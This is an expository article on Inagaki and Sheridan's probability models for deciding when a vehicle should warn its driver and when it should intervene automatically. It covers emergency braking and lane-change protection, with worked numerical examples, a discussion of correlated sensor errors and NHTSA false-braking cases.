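# Warning or Automatic Intervention: Probability Models for Deciding When a Machine Should Take Control

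## The choice between warning a person and acting for them

Many machines can now detect a danger that the person operating them has missed. Suppose a car brakes hard while the driver behind it is looking away, and a sensor in the following car detects the closing gap. The following car can sound an alarm or apply its own brakes. Sounding the alarm is support by warning, in which the machine alerts the person, who decides whether to act. Braking is support by action, in which the machine acts, or in other cases blocks an action, without waiting for the person.

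Designers of aircraft and power stations face the same choice, and since the late 1990s some researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have used probability to compare the options. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), by Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the braking scene as one of its two main examples. They point out that if the car could always determine correctly what the situation required, it should brake, because people sometimes ignore warnings and always need time to interpret them. But real sensors make mistakes, and a mistaken alarm does less harm than a mistaken emergency stop, which can get the car hit from behind.

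Looking away from the road is only one of the ways drivers fail. Inagaki and Sheridan use the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the critical facts, understanding what they mean for one's goal, and foreseeing what will happen next. A driver searching for a street name has failed to perceive the critical facts. One who sees the brake lights but thinks the car ahead is braking only lightly has failed to understand them. Even a driver with full situation awareness can run out of time. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) cites a large 1979 study of traffic accidents whose in-depth investigators named recognition errors as definite causes more often than decision errors (41.4% against 28.6%). An alarm should help most when the driver has not noticed the danger, provided that it leaves time to brake.

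### Hits, misses and false alarms

The models describe a machine's mistakes with conditional probabilities. The conditional probability P(B|A), read as "the probability of B given A", is the share of the occasions when A holds on which B holds too:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Inagaki and Sheridan write U for a situation that is truly unsafe and S for one that is truly safe. Quotation marks show the machine's judgment, so "U" means that the machine has classed the situation as unsafe, rightly or wrongly. Four probabilities then describe how well it reads the road:

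- P("U"|U), a hit: the danger is real and the machine detects it.
- P("S"|U), a miss: the danger is real and the machine classes the situation as safe.
- P("U"|S), a false alarm: there is no danger and the machine reports one.
- P("S"|S), a correct rejection: there is no danger and the machine stays quiet.

The hit and miss probabilities add up to one, as do the false alarm and correct rejection probabilities, so one number from each pair is enough. If a detector catches 95 of every 100 hard stops by the car ahead, its hit probability is 0.95 and its miss probability is 0.05. Finding its false alarm probability requires a separate count of how often it reports a hard stop when the car ahead is not braking hard. A more sensitive setting catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan remark that engineers, being conservative, tend to accept extra false alarms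 to avoid misses.

P("U"|U) is the chance of an alarm given a danger. A driver who hears the alarm wants to know P(U|"U"), the chance of a danger given an alarm. This can be far lower if dangers are rare, because it depends on the base rate, which is how often dangers occur whether or not the system detects them.

The machine also has to judge whether the driver is acting. A means that the driver is acting and NA that the driver is not, while "A" and "NA" are the machine's corresponding judgments. A full state of the world combines the actual condition of the road with what the driver is actually doing, so (U, NA) is the opening scene, in which the road is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing about it. To combine the machine's two judgments, Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors about the road and errors about the driver are statistically independent, so the chance of both together is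 the product of their separate chances. If the car misreads the road 5% of the time and the driver 2% of the time, it misreads both with probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one time in a thousand. A fault that disabled both sensors at once would break the assumption.

### Authority and who starts its transfer

Authority is the power to decide which action is carried out, and responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. When a car brakes by itself, authority over the brakes passes from the driver to the machine for a few seconds. Researchers call a transfer in either direction trading of authority. In sharing, by contrast, the person and the machine work on one function at the same time. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives power steering as an example of sharing, because the machine adds its force to the driver's.

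Airline pilots trade authority with the automation throughout a flight. They usually control both course and height at takeoff, may hand over height during the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the landing. These trades are human-initiated, meaning that a pilot decides on and commands each one. The emergency brake is machine-initiated because the machine triggers it without a human command, so for a while the driver is not in charge.

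Responsibility does not pass to the machine as easily as control does. Inagaki and Sheridan describe an operator who formally has full authority but almost no time to use it. After an accident, people may blame that operator, even in court, and Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that this is wise.

### Ten levels of automation

Researchers commonly use a ten-level scale to describe how much a machine does on its own. The scale originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan published a simplified version in 1992, which runs roughly as follows.

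| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts automatically, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
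| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

A warning that calls for a particular action is at level 4. Inagaki's example is the collision avoidance system on airliners, which issues instructions such as "climb, climb, climb". Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds but may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. The system cannot fly the manoeuvre itself.

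Level 5 needs the person's approval, which a driver who is looking away cannot give. For the braking scene, the realistic alternatives to a warning therefore start at level 6. Inagaki places at this level an automatic system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. The system first gives a "pull-up" warning and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the recovery. Some pre-crash systems in cars work the same way: they tighten the seat belts, warn the driver, and brake if the driver is late to respond. These systems fit the scale a little loosely, because the pilot or driver prevents the intervention by acting first, which is not exactly a veto. A car that braked at once and told the driver afterwards would be at level 7.

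A single level of automation can also hide differences between a machine's functions. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should set separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Even a machine that only warns may control what the person knows. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, for example, an airliner's automation may delay the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew at the worst moment.

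### Human-centred automation and Rouse's observation

The disputed step is the one from level 5 to level 6. Under the principle of human-centred automation, the person must keep final authority over the machine. Billings (1991) set out this principle for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, arguing that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. Billings also set conditions for effective command. The pilot must be involved in the operation, and therefore informed about it. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, so the automation must behave predictably. The automation should also monitor the pilot, and each must have information about the other's intended actions.

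Inagaki interprets the principle as being violated only by machines at level 6 or above. Aviation guidance is less strict. The *Human Factors Training Manual* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, allows automation to take command in predefined situations, provided that people can easily override it. Billings also accepted that designers must automate a task when it is too urgent for people to perform effectively and cannot be simplified.

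Warnings that leave the pilot in command have a good record. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground fell sharply after airliners began to carry ground proximity warnings in 1975. But a crew can heed such a warning and still crash. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as the alert sounded but forgot that they had extended the speed brake, a panel that slows the aircraft. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract it automatically could have saved them, since a pilot who demands full thrust hardly ever wants the speed brake out.

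William Rouse, an American engineer who studied computer aids for pilots, raised a more general difficulty in 1988. When people most need help, Rouse wrote, "humans will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". A person with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise a machine could probably do the job without it. Rouse concluded that the machine itself may sometimes have to start the help. The driver in the opening scene, for example, has not seen the brake lights and so will not ask for help. That driver is also neither informed nor involved, so Billings's conditions are not met. Whether the person should then lose final authority, and for how long, depends partly on what the machine is doing. Inagaki distinguishes a machine's authority to act when a person cannot from its authority to stop a person from doing what he or she wants, and expects serious objections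 only to the second.

### From lists to probability models

Research on dividing work between people and machines began with a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which listed eleven statements about which of the two was better at what. According to the list, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, reasoning deductively, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, note that researchers were still citing the list sixty years later.

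The list does not settle who should act in the braking scene, because braking requires both a fast response, which favours the machine, and a judgment about whether the danger is real, which on Fitts's account favours the driver. Critics said the list was too general and contained no quantities. Sheridan added that using it would require data for the particular context, and that such data mostly did not exist. The list was also static, so once a designer had given a function to the person, the person kept it, however tired or hurried they became.

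Adaptive automation was the response to this last complaint. It moves work between person and machine during operation, according to set criteria such as the person's workload or a critical event. Rouse traced the idea to a 1974 project at the University of Illinois, sponsored by the US Air Force, on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. While getting the technology to work, the investigators found that the pilot and the computer could choose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They tried to settle such conflicts with Fitts's list, grew frustrated, and asked why a task had to be assigned to only the pilot or only the computer when either could often do it acceptably.

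Laboratory experiments gave mixed answers about whether the person or the computer should decide when automation takes over. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people managing several tasks handled one of them, resource management, more efficiently when they decided when to switch on the automation. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly, letting people decide might be less beneficial than letting the computer decide. Harris, Hancock and Arthur had found in 1993 that tired people were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to, much as Rouse would have predicted.

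In 2001 Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant, at automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, but level 7 was best for the operators' mental workload, so the best level depended on what the designer chose to measure. Inagaki concluded in the 2003 chapter that qualitative discussion could not settle who should have authority, and called for experiments, simulations and mathematical models.

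A designer or regulator who follows that advice starts with a model of the situation. The model depends on whether the person has failed to do something necessary, such as braking, or is about to do something dangerous, such as changing lanes into the path of a faster car. The designer then adds how often each state of the world occurs and how much harm each mistake does, because the error probabilities mean little without this information. A warning also requires an estimate of the response probability, the chance that the person does the right thing in time. That chance shrinks as the warning comes later, so the next decision is timing. In some systems, authority will have to pass from the person to the machine as time runs out. The design is then tested in simulators and compared with machines already in service. Someone must then decide who has final authority and who is responsible for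 the result.

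## Modelling a missing action: the driver who does not brake

In the braking scene, the traffic requires an action that the driver has not taken. Inagaki and Sheridan sort a driver's possible actions into those the situation requires, those it merely allows and those it rules out, and then ask whether the machine detects the action. Two of the six combinations call for support: a required action that the machine does not detect, and a ruled-out action that it does. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) calls the first "omission-like" and the second "commission-like". Failing to brake is an omission, which is easier to model because a car can readily detect whether someone is pressing the brake pedal.

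### Traffic first, driver second

The machine in the model has two functions. Situation monitoring classes the traffic as "U" or "S", where unsafe means that the car ahead is braking hard. Behaviour checking then establishes whether the driver is braking, but it runs only after a "U". The rules are short:

- If the machine judges the traffic "S", it does not check the driver and gives no support.
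- If it judges the traffic "U" and the driver "A", it leaves the driver alone.
- If it judges the traffic "U" and the driver "NA", it gives support.

Support means an alarm in one design and automatic emergency braking in the other. Up to that point the two designs are identical.

Assessing the traffic before the driver makes sense because not braking is normal. On a clear road nearly every driver is "NA" nearly all the time, so checking the driver first would reveal very little. The drawback is that if the machine misses a hard stop, it never runs the check on the driver, however accurate that check is.

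Both designs follow the same rules, so they trigger on the same occasions in every state of the world, and therefore for any mixture of states. They differ only in what happens after they trigger.

### The six expressions

The machine triggers when it classifies the traffic as "U" and the driver as "NA". In a given state, the probability of triggering is the probability that it classifies the traffic as "U", given the true traffic, multiplied by the probability that it classifies the driver as "NA", given what the driver is actually doing. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are independent.

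In (U, NA), the state of the opening scene, the machine has to get both judgments right. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the automatic brakes work whenever the machine applies them, so a correct trigger prevents the accident. An alarm prevents it only if the driver responds, which adds one more factor. They write this factor as P(IA|warning), where IA stands for "initiates an action". It is the response probability, r. With their equation numbers, the results are:

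(1) Warning: P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × r

(4) Action: P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

In (U, A) the driver is already braking, so any support is unnecessary. The machine gives it when it reads the traffic correctly but fails to notice the braking:

(2) Warning: P(unnecessary support | U, A) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A)

(5) Action: P(unnecessary support | U, A) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A)

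In (S, NA) there is no hard stop ahead and the driver, quite properly, is not braking. Support here is inappropriate. It follows from a false alarm about the traffic and a correct reading of the driver:

(3) Warning: P(inappropriate support | S, NA) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

(6) Action: P(inappropriate support | S, NA) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

Equations (3) and (6) imply that checking whether the driver is braking gives almost no protection against false alarms, because the driver really is not braking and a good check confirms it. Keeping inappropriate support rare therefore depends almost entirely on keeping P("U"|S) small.

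### A worked example

Inagaki and Sheridan give only the algebra, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the machine detects 95% of hard stops (P("U"|U) = 0.95) and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand safe situations (P("U"|S) = 0.001). It recognises a driver who is not braking 99% of the time, and wrongly classes a braking driver as inactive 1% of the time. Seven in ten drivers respond to the alarm in time, so r = 0.7.

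| True state | Result | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (U, NA) | Accident prevented | 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.658 | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941 |
| (U, A) | Unnecessary support | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| (S, NA) | Inappropriate support | 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | 0.00099 |

If the car ahead brakes hard on 10,000 occasions and the driver does nothing, either design triggers on 9,405 of them. The machine misses the hard stop on 500 of the others, and on the remaining 95 it detects the stop but wrongly registers the driver as braking. With automatic braking, only those 595 occasions end in an accident. With an alarm, about 2,820 more do, because the driver does not respond to it in time. The warning design therefore leads to nearly six times as many accidents.

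Even with perfect sensors, the warning design would prevent only 70% of the accidents, fewer than the braking design prevents with imperfect sensors.

The figure of 0.941 is generous in one respect, because the calculation counts every (U, NA) occasion as an accident unless the machine steps in. Some drivers would look up and brake without help, so both designs would prevent fewer accidents than the table implies.

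A designer needs base rates to compare the gain in the top row with the 0.00099 in the bottom row. The top row is a share of dangerous occasions, and the bottom row is a share of safe ones, which are far more common.

### Cases the model leaves out

Two judgments about traffic and two about the driver make four states, and Inagaki and Sheridan evaluate three. The missing one is (S, A), in which the driver is braking although the car ahead is not, perhaps to slow down for a junction. The same reasoning gives the probability of support there:

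P("U"|S) × P("NA"|A) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is one occasion in 100,000. The machine has to make two unlikely mistakes at once. Inagaki and Sheridan call the probability of the equivalent double error in their lane-change model negligible if the errors are independent, and the omission is reasonable on the same condition.

The model also does not cover a driver who brakes too gently. Inagaki and Sheridan's rule refers to "a proper control action", but their remark that braking is easy to detect is about whether the driver is braking at all. If the machine counts any pressure on the pedal as "A", it will not help a driver who has seen the brake lights but underestimated how hard the car ahead is stopping. To count only sufficient braking as "A", the machine must first work out how much is sufficient. That is harder than detecting braking, and an error rate of 1% may be optimistic for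 it.

### Equal probabilities and unequal harm

The two designs have the same rates of unnecessary and inappropriate support, but the consequences differ. For unnecessary support, in (U, A), the difference is small and if anything favours automatic braking. An alarm that tells drivers to do what they are already doing may confuse or annoy them. Automatic brakes add to the driver's own braking, so the car may slow a little harder than the driver expected.

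When support is inappropriate, in (S, NA), a false alarm is irritating, and Inagaki and Sheridan worry that it will make drivers distrust the system. A false emergency stop is more dangerous because it risks a rear-end collision. A driver who braked hard in response to a false alarm would create the same hazard, but a driver can look at the road before braking.

Complaints to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) suggest that this hazard is real. In an investigation of false emergency braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, NHTSA counted 347 reports, including 24 crashes, 13 incidents with injuries and one with a death. By the time it upgraded its inquiry into Honda CR-V and Accord cars, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of inadvertent braking. It listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. These are reports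 of an alleged defect, and some may have other causes. Honda's analysis suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits.

Some false braking is less dangerous. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year inquiry, covering 695,000 Teslas, into "phantom braking". The braking came from driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control, not the emergency brake. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it, and the driver overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The agency had reports on about 25,900 vehicles and identified no collisions. So the harm of a false intervention depends a good deal on how hard the car brakes and whether the driver can cancel the braking. Inagaki and Sheridan's model includes only one kind of automatic braking, an emergency stop.

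### Errors that occur together

The products in the six expressions are exact only if the errors are independent. The general formula for two events X and Y has an extra term:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the events are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than chance would produce.

Medical testing shows how large the extra term can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 1,299 people without bowel cancer who took the same stool test twice. The test was wrongly positive for 129 people the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Repeating one test on one person is an extreme case, because whatever caused the first false positive is often still there. A car's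 two functions measure different things, but they may still share a computer, a power supply or a data connection.

For the braking model it is possible to work out how much this could matter. Two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer of them occurs alone, which puts a ceiling on each product. There is a floor as well, because two events that are each very likely must sometimes coincide. If the individual error rates in the example stay fixed, the probability of triggering can vary as follows:

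| True state | If errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (U, NA) | 0.9405 | 0.940 | 0.950 |
| (U, A) | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.010 |
| (S, NA) | 0.00099 | 0 | 0.001 |
| (S, A) | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.001 |

In the three states that Inagaki and Sheridan evaluate, correlation between the machine's errors can hardly raise the probability of support. In (U, NA) it would help slightly, because either error alone stops the support, so errors that coincide stop it on fewer occasions than errors that occur separately. In (S, A), the state they leave out, support requires two rare errors at once. A shared fault could produce both, so correlation can raise the probability a hundredfold. Even a correlation coefficient of 0.1 would raise it from 1 in 100,000 to about 32 in 100,000.

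The sensors behind a single judgment can also have correlated faults. Many cars combine cameras and radar so that one can make up for the other. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the methods for combining them often assume independent faults. This assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera, because the radar still measures distance. The assumption can fail when software corrupts or delays the data before the car combines them, or when a sensor is misaligned but otherwise appears to work normally.

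A recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in November 2026 involved a fault similar to a misaligned sensor. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the radar software reverted to a default setting that placed the radar too far to the left. The truck could then mistake slow or stationary objects in the next lane for obstacles in its own, and brake. The manufacturer, Paccar, estimated that only 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the defect. The errors would be concentrated in those few trucks and would recur there, so a fleet-wide average of P("U"|S) would be too high for the sound trucks and too low for the faulty ones.

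### When the machine and the driver miss the same danger

The correlation between the machine's misses and the driver's is more serious. P("U"|U) is the share of all hard stops that the machine detects, but Equations (1) and (4) apply it to the hard stops that the driver has not reacted to, and these may be unusually difficult to see.

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied this problem in breast cancer screening, where a computer marks suspicious features on an X-ray for a human reader to examine. They write the probability that the computer and the reader both miss a cancer as the product of their separate probabilities of missing it, plus a covariance. If the covariance is high, the computer tends to miss the same cancers as the reader and helps less than its overall accuracy suggests. A computer that is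 good at the cases readers find hardest could be very useful even if it does much worse on the others.

The effect on the braking example can be large. Suppose that in 1,000 hard stops the driver fails to react to 100 and the machine misses 50. If the failures are independent, 5 of the machine's misses are among the driver's 100, and the machine detects 95% of the stops that the driver fails to react to. If instead 30 of the machine's misses are among the driver's 100, it still detects 95% of all hard stops, but only 70% of those that the driver fails to react to. The chance that both fail on the same stop rises from 0.005 to 0.03, so the covariance is 0.025. Automatic braking then prevents 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693 of the accidents instead of 0.941, and a warning prevents 0.485 instead of 0.658.

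Glare could plausibly cause both the driver and a camera-based system to miss a hard stop. In crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, NHTSA found that the system had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not alerted the driver to the problem until immediately before impact. But the two failures can also be negatively correlated. A driver who is reading a phone on a clear day can miss a hard stop that the sensors should detect easily. Which effect is larger depends on the sensors and on why drivers fail to react, so a designer should measure the hit probability on the occasions when drivers do not react, and not only on hard stops in general.

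None of this changes which design prevents more accidents. Let D be the true probability of a correct trigger in (U, NA), whatever the correlations. Automatic braking prevents a share D of the accidents and a warning prevents D × r, where r is at most one. Inagaki and Sheridan's conclusion that action is always more effective than warning at preventing accidents therefore holds even when errors are not independent, provided that the brakes always work and both designs trigger at the same moment.

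### Automatic braking that does not prevent the crash

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the machine can reliably sound an alarm or apply the brakes whenever it decides to. This is easy to accept for an alarm. For brakes, they also have to assume that applying them is enough to avoid the accident. Let e be the probability that it is. Equation (4) then becomes:

P(accident prevented | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × e

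For action now to prevent more accidents than warning, e must be greater than r. In the example, with r at 0.7, automatic braking that succeeds 90% of the time prevents 84.6% of the accidents and keeps most of its advantage over the alarm. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, it prevents 56.4%, fewer than the alarm does.

An icy road makes the driver's braking less effective as well as the machine's, so it lowers both r and e and does not by itself reverse the order. The order reverses when the machine brakes more weakly or later than a driver who has heard an alarm. Some manufacturers have designed their systems that way. Inagaki reports that in Japan the automatic brake in pre-crash safety systems was at that time meant to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid it. Regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car performed every emergency action for them.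 Such a system might have a low value of e and still be worth having, because a slower impact does less harm. The model leaves out this benefit, since in it an accident is either prevented or not.

Newer systems aim to avoid the collision, but regulators do not yet assume they always can. In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that would have required automatic emergency braking on new passenger vehicles from 2029. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the agency was extending the deadline by two years because the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

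### Triggering at different moments

P("U"|U) and P("U"|S) have the same values in both designs only if both machines assess the traffic at the same moment. In practice there is good reason to time them differently, because an alarm has to come early enough for the driver to respond, whereas automatic braking can start later. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting gives the machine more information and so reduces false alarms, but leaves a driver less time to respond to a warning.

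Suppose that P("U"|S) is 0.005 when an alarm would still be useful and falls to 0.001 by the last moment when braking can prevent a crash. The probability of inappropriate support is then 0.00495 for the warning and 0.00099 for the automatic braking. The designs no longer trigger equally often, and there are five false alarms for every false emergency stop. Some drivers will also have started to brake in the meantime, moving from (U, NA) to (U, A), so fewer situations require the machine to intervene.

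A designer could also delay the alarm until the later moment. False alarms would then be as rare as false stops, but fewer drivers would respond in time. If r fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the warning would prevent only 0.376 of the accidents. Automatic braking can also start too late for the car to stop, which lowers e. The model keeps r constant and sets e to one, but in a moving car both depend on how many seconds are left before the collision.

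## Modelling a wrong action: the driver who changes lanes into traffic

In an example from Inagaki, a driver on a motorway comes up behind a slow vehicle and decides to overtake. A car in the next lane has almost gone past, and the driver begins to steer in behind it without noticing a faster car further back. This is an error of commission, because traffic conditions rule out the lane change. The machine has no missing action to supply, so it can only block the lane change or warn the driver to stop.

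Letting a machine block a driver's action is more controversial than letting it supply a missing one. Inagaki (2018) warns in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?") that the arguments for supplying a missing action do not apply to blocking.

Inagaki and Sheridan model lane changing separately and compare a warning with two kinds of support by action. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder.

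Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, describe a simulated car with both warnings and automatic intervention. If the driver could partly see the other car through the front window, the system sounded a warning and more than tripled the torque needed to turn the wheel. If the other car was in the blind spot, the system disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres and steered away from the hazard.

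### Intent first, traffic second

The braking model assesses the traffic before the driver, and the lane-change model does the opposite. The machine monitors the driver continuously for signs of an intended lane change, and checks the next lane only when it finds them:

- If it judges the driver "NA", it keeps monitoring and gives no support.
- If it judges the driver "A" and the traffic "S", it leaves the driver alone.
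- If it judges the driver "A" and the traffic "U", it gives support.

A fast car in the next lane is a danger only to a driver who moves into that lane, whereas a car braking hard ahead is a danger whatever the driver behind it intends. U therefore means "unsafe for the action the driver is about to take", and the machine has to identify the action before it can assess the traffic. Both models start with the rarer event, the hard stop in one and the lane change in the other.

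Inagaki and Sheridan reverse the state of the world to match, so (A, U) represents a driver changing lanes into danger. The order of the checks does not affect the multiplication, since support requires both judgments. As in the braking model, a miss at the first check prevents the second from running.

### The nine expressions

In (A, U), the machine has to judge both the driver and the traffic correctly. Hard protection then prevents the accident, on the assumption that the block always works. With the other two designs the driver must also abandon the lane change, which Inagaki and Sheridan write as BO, for "breaks off". With their equation numbers:

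(7) Warning: P(accident prevented | A, U) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

(11) Hard protection: P(accident prevented | A, U) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

(12) Soft protection: P(accident prevented | A, U) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

P(BO|warning), the probability that the driver breaks off the lane change after a warning, is the response probability r again, except that the right response is now to stop an action. Hard protection raises the break-off probability to one, its maximum, so it prevents at least as many accidents as either alternative.

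The equations do not show whether soft protection is better than a warning. That depends on which one leads more drivers to abandon the lane change, and a driver cannot tell from a stiff wheel alone why it is resisting. Itoh (2008), in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, discusses simulator trials in which one vehicle was in the driver's blind spot and another was visible in the mirror. Soft protection did not prevent every crash. Itoh suggests that a driver who crashed had thought the wheel was resisting because of the visible vehicle.

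In (A, S) the lane change is safe, so any support is inappropriate. All three designs give it equally often:

(8), (13) P(inappropriate support | A, S) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|S)

A driver who is staying in lane needs no support, whether or not a faster car is approaching. Here too the probabilities are the same for every design:

(9), (14) P(unnecessary support | NA, S) = P("A"|NA) × P("U"|S)

(10), (15) P(unnecessary support | NA, U) = P("A"|NA) × P("U"|U)

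In each pair, the lower number is the equation for a warning and the higher one covers both kinds of protection.

### A worked example

These numbers are again illustrative. Suppose the machine detects 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of unsafe situations. It wrongly classifies 2% of safe situations as unsafe, and 5% of drivers who are staying in lane as about to change lanes. When it correctly tries to stop a lane change, 70% of drivers abandon the manoeuvre after a warning and 80% do so when the steering wheel resists.

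| True state | Result | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, U) | Accident prevented | 0.599 | 0.684 | 0.855 |
| (A, S) | Inappropriate support | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| (NA, S) | Unnecessary support | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| (NA, U) | Unnecessary support | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

In 1,000 lane changes into danger, the machine misses the driver's intention 100 times and misjudges the traffic another 45 times. Those 145 accidents happen under every design. Soft protection allows 171 more, because some drivers push through the resistance, and a warning allows about 257 more. The warning design leads to nearly three times as many accidents as hard protection, compared with nearly six times as many in the braking example, which used the same response probability. The ratio is smaller here because the machine misses more, so better sensing would strengthen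 the case for automatic intervention over a warning.

Better detection of intent does not reduce inappropriate support. If the machine detected every intended lane change, the figure for (A, S) would rise slightly, from 0.018 to 0.020. Only a lower P("U"|S) would reduce it, and Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that this is easy to achieve, partly because no single threshold suits every driver. A gap that one driver readily accepts may seem unsafe to another. A hard stop by the car ahead is a fairly definite event, but whether a gap is safe is partly a matter of opinion, so some drivers will regard a warning as false when the designer would call it correct.

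The consequences of inappropriate support again depend on the design. A mistaken warning is annoying, mistaken soft protection makes the driver push harder, and mistaken hard protection prevents a lane change that would have been safe. Even this is usually milder than a mistaken emergency stop, since the car stays in its lane and keeps moving.

### Blocks that the driver does not notice

At the (NA, U) rate of 0.0475, a driver who stays in lane while 100 faster cars pass would get about five needless warnings and hear every one. Either kind of protection would trigger just as often, but a driver can feel the resistance only by turning the wheel. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that someone with no intention of changing lanes will not turn it, so the protection could switch on and off without the driver knowing.

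This advantage disappears if the car sounds an alert whenever it applies protection. Without an alert, though, a driver who tries to steer will find the wheel stiff or useless and not know why. Muslim and Itoh's system used an audible alarm with both kinds of protection, partly to avoid such surprises. It activated only after the driver had turned the wheel by more than 0.088 radians, about five degrees, towards a lane with a vehicle in the critical area, so a driver who was merely looking around would not set it off. Protection that starts earlier, on signs of intent alone, will sometimes annoy drivers if it sounds an alert and baffle them if it doesn't.

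Inagaki and Sheridan's argument also holds only if the block leaves ordinary steering alone. Drivers make small corrections all the time and would notice a locked wheel at the next bend.

### Reading intent from mirror glances

To stop a lane change in time, the machine has to infer what the driver is going to do, whereas a brake pedal sensor registers an action already taken. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore think that P("A"|NA) may be too large to neglect.

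They suggest using the driver's glances at the side mirror. Zhou, Itoh and Inagaki (2009), in *Eye movement-based inference of truck driver's intent of changing lanes*, observed a truck driver on real roads and ordinary drivers in a simulator. In both settings, glances at the side mirror and the speedometer became frequent before a lane change. According to Itoh, mirror glances increase rapidly from about ten seconds before the manoeuvre. The method counts them over a ten-second period and assigns one of four levels of intent:

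| Mirror glances | Level of intent |
|---|---|
| None | Extremely low |
| One | Low |
| Two or three | Middle |
| Four or more | High |

A designer then has to choose which level of intent counts as "A". The low level can appear about 20 seconds before a lane change, but a single glance triggers it, and careful drivers glance at their mirrors even when they aren't changing lanes. Requiring the high level should reduce false detections but misses more real lane changes. Zhou and colleagues detected high-level intent in an average of 80% of lane changes by the time the manoeuvre began. With P("A"|A) at 0.8 instead of 0.9, hard protection in the worked example would prevent 76% of the accidents instead of 85.5%.

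The lane changes that the method misses may be the more dangerous ones. Zhou and colleagues report that a risky lane change may occur when the method does not detect intent at the high level. This is probably because drivers who hardly check the mirror give the machine little to detect and are more likely to overlook a car behind them. P("A"|A) would then be lower in (A, U) than in lane changes generally. If it were only 0.6 there, hard protection would prevent 0.57 of the accidents, soft protection 0.456 and a warning 0.399. The ranking would stay the same, but every design would prevent far fewer accidents than the average detection rate implies.

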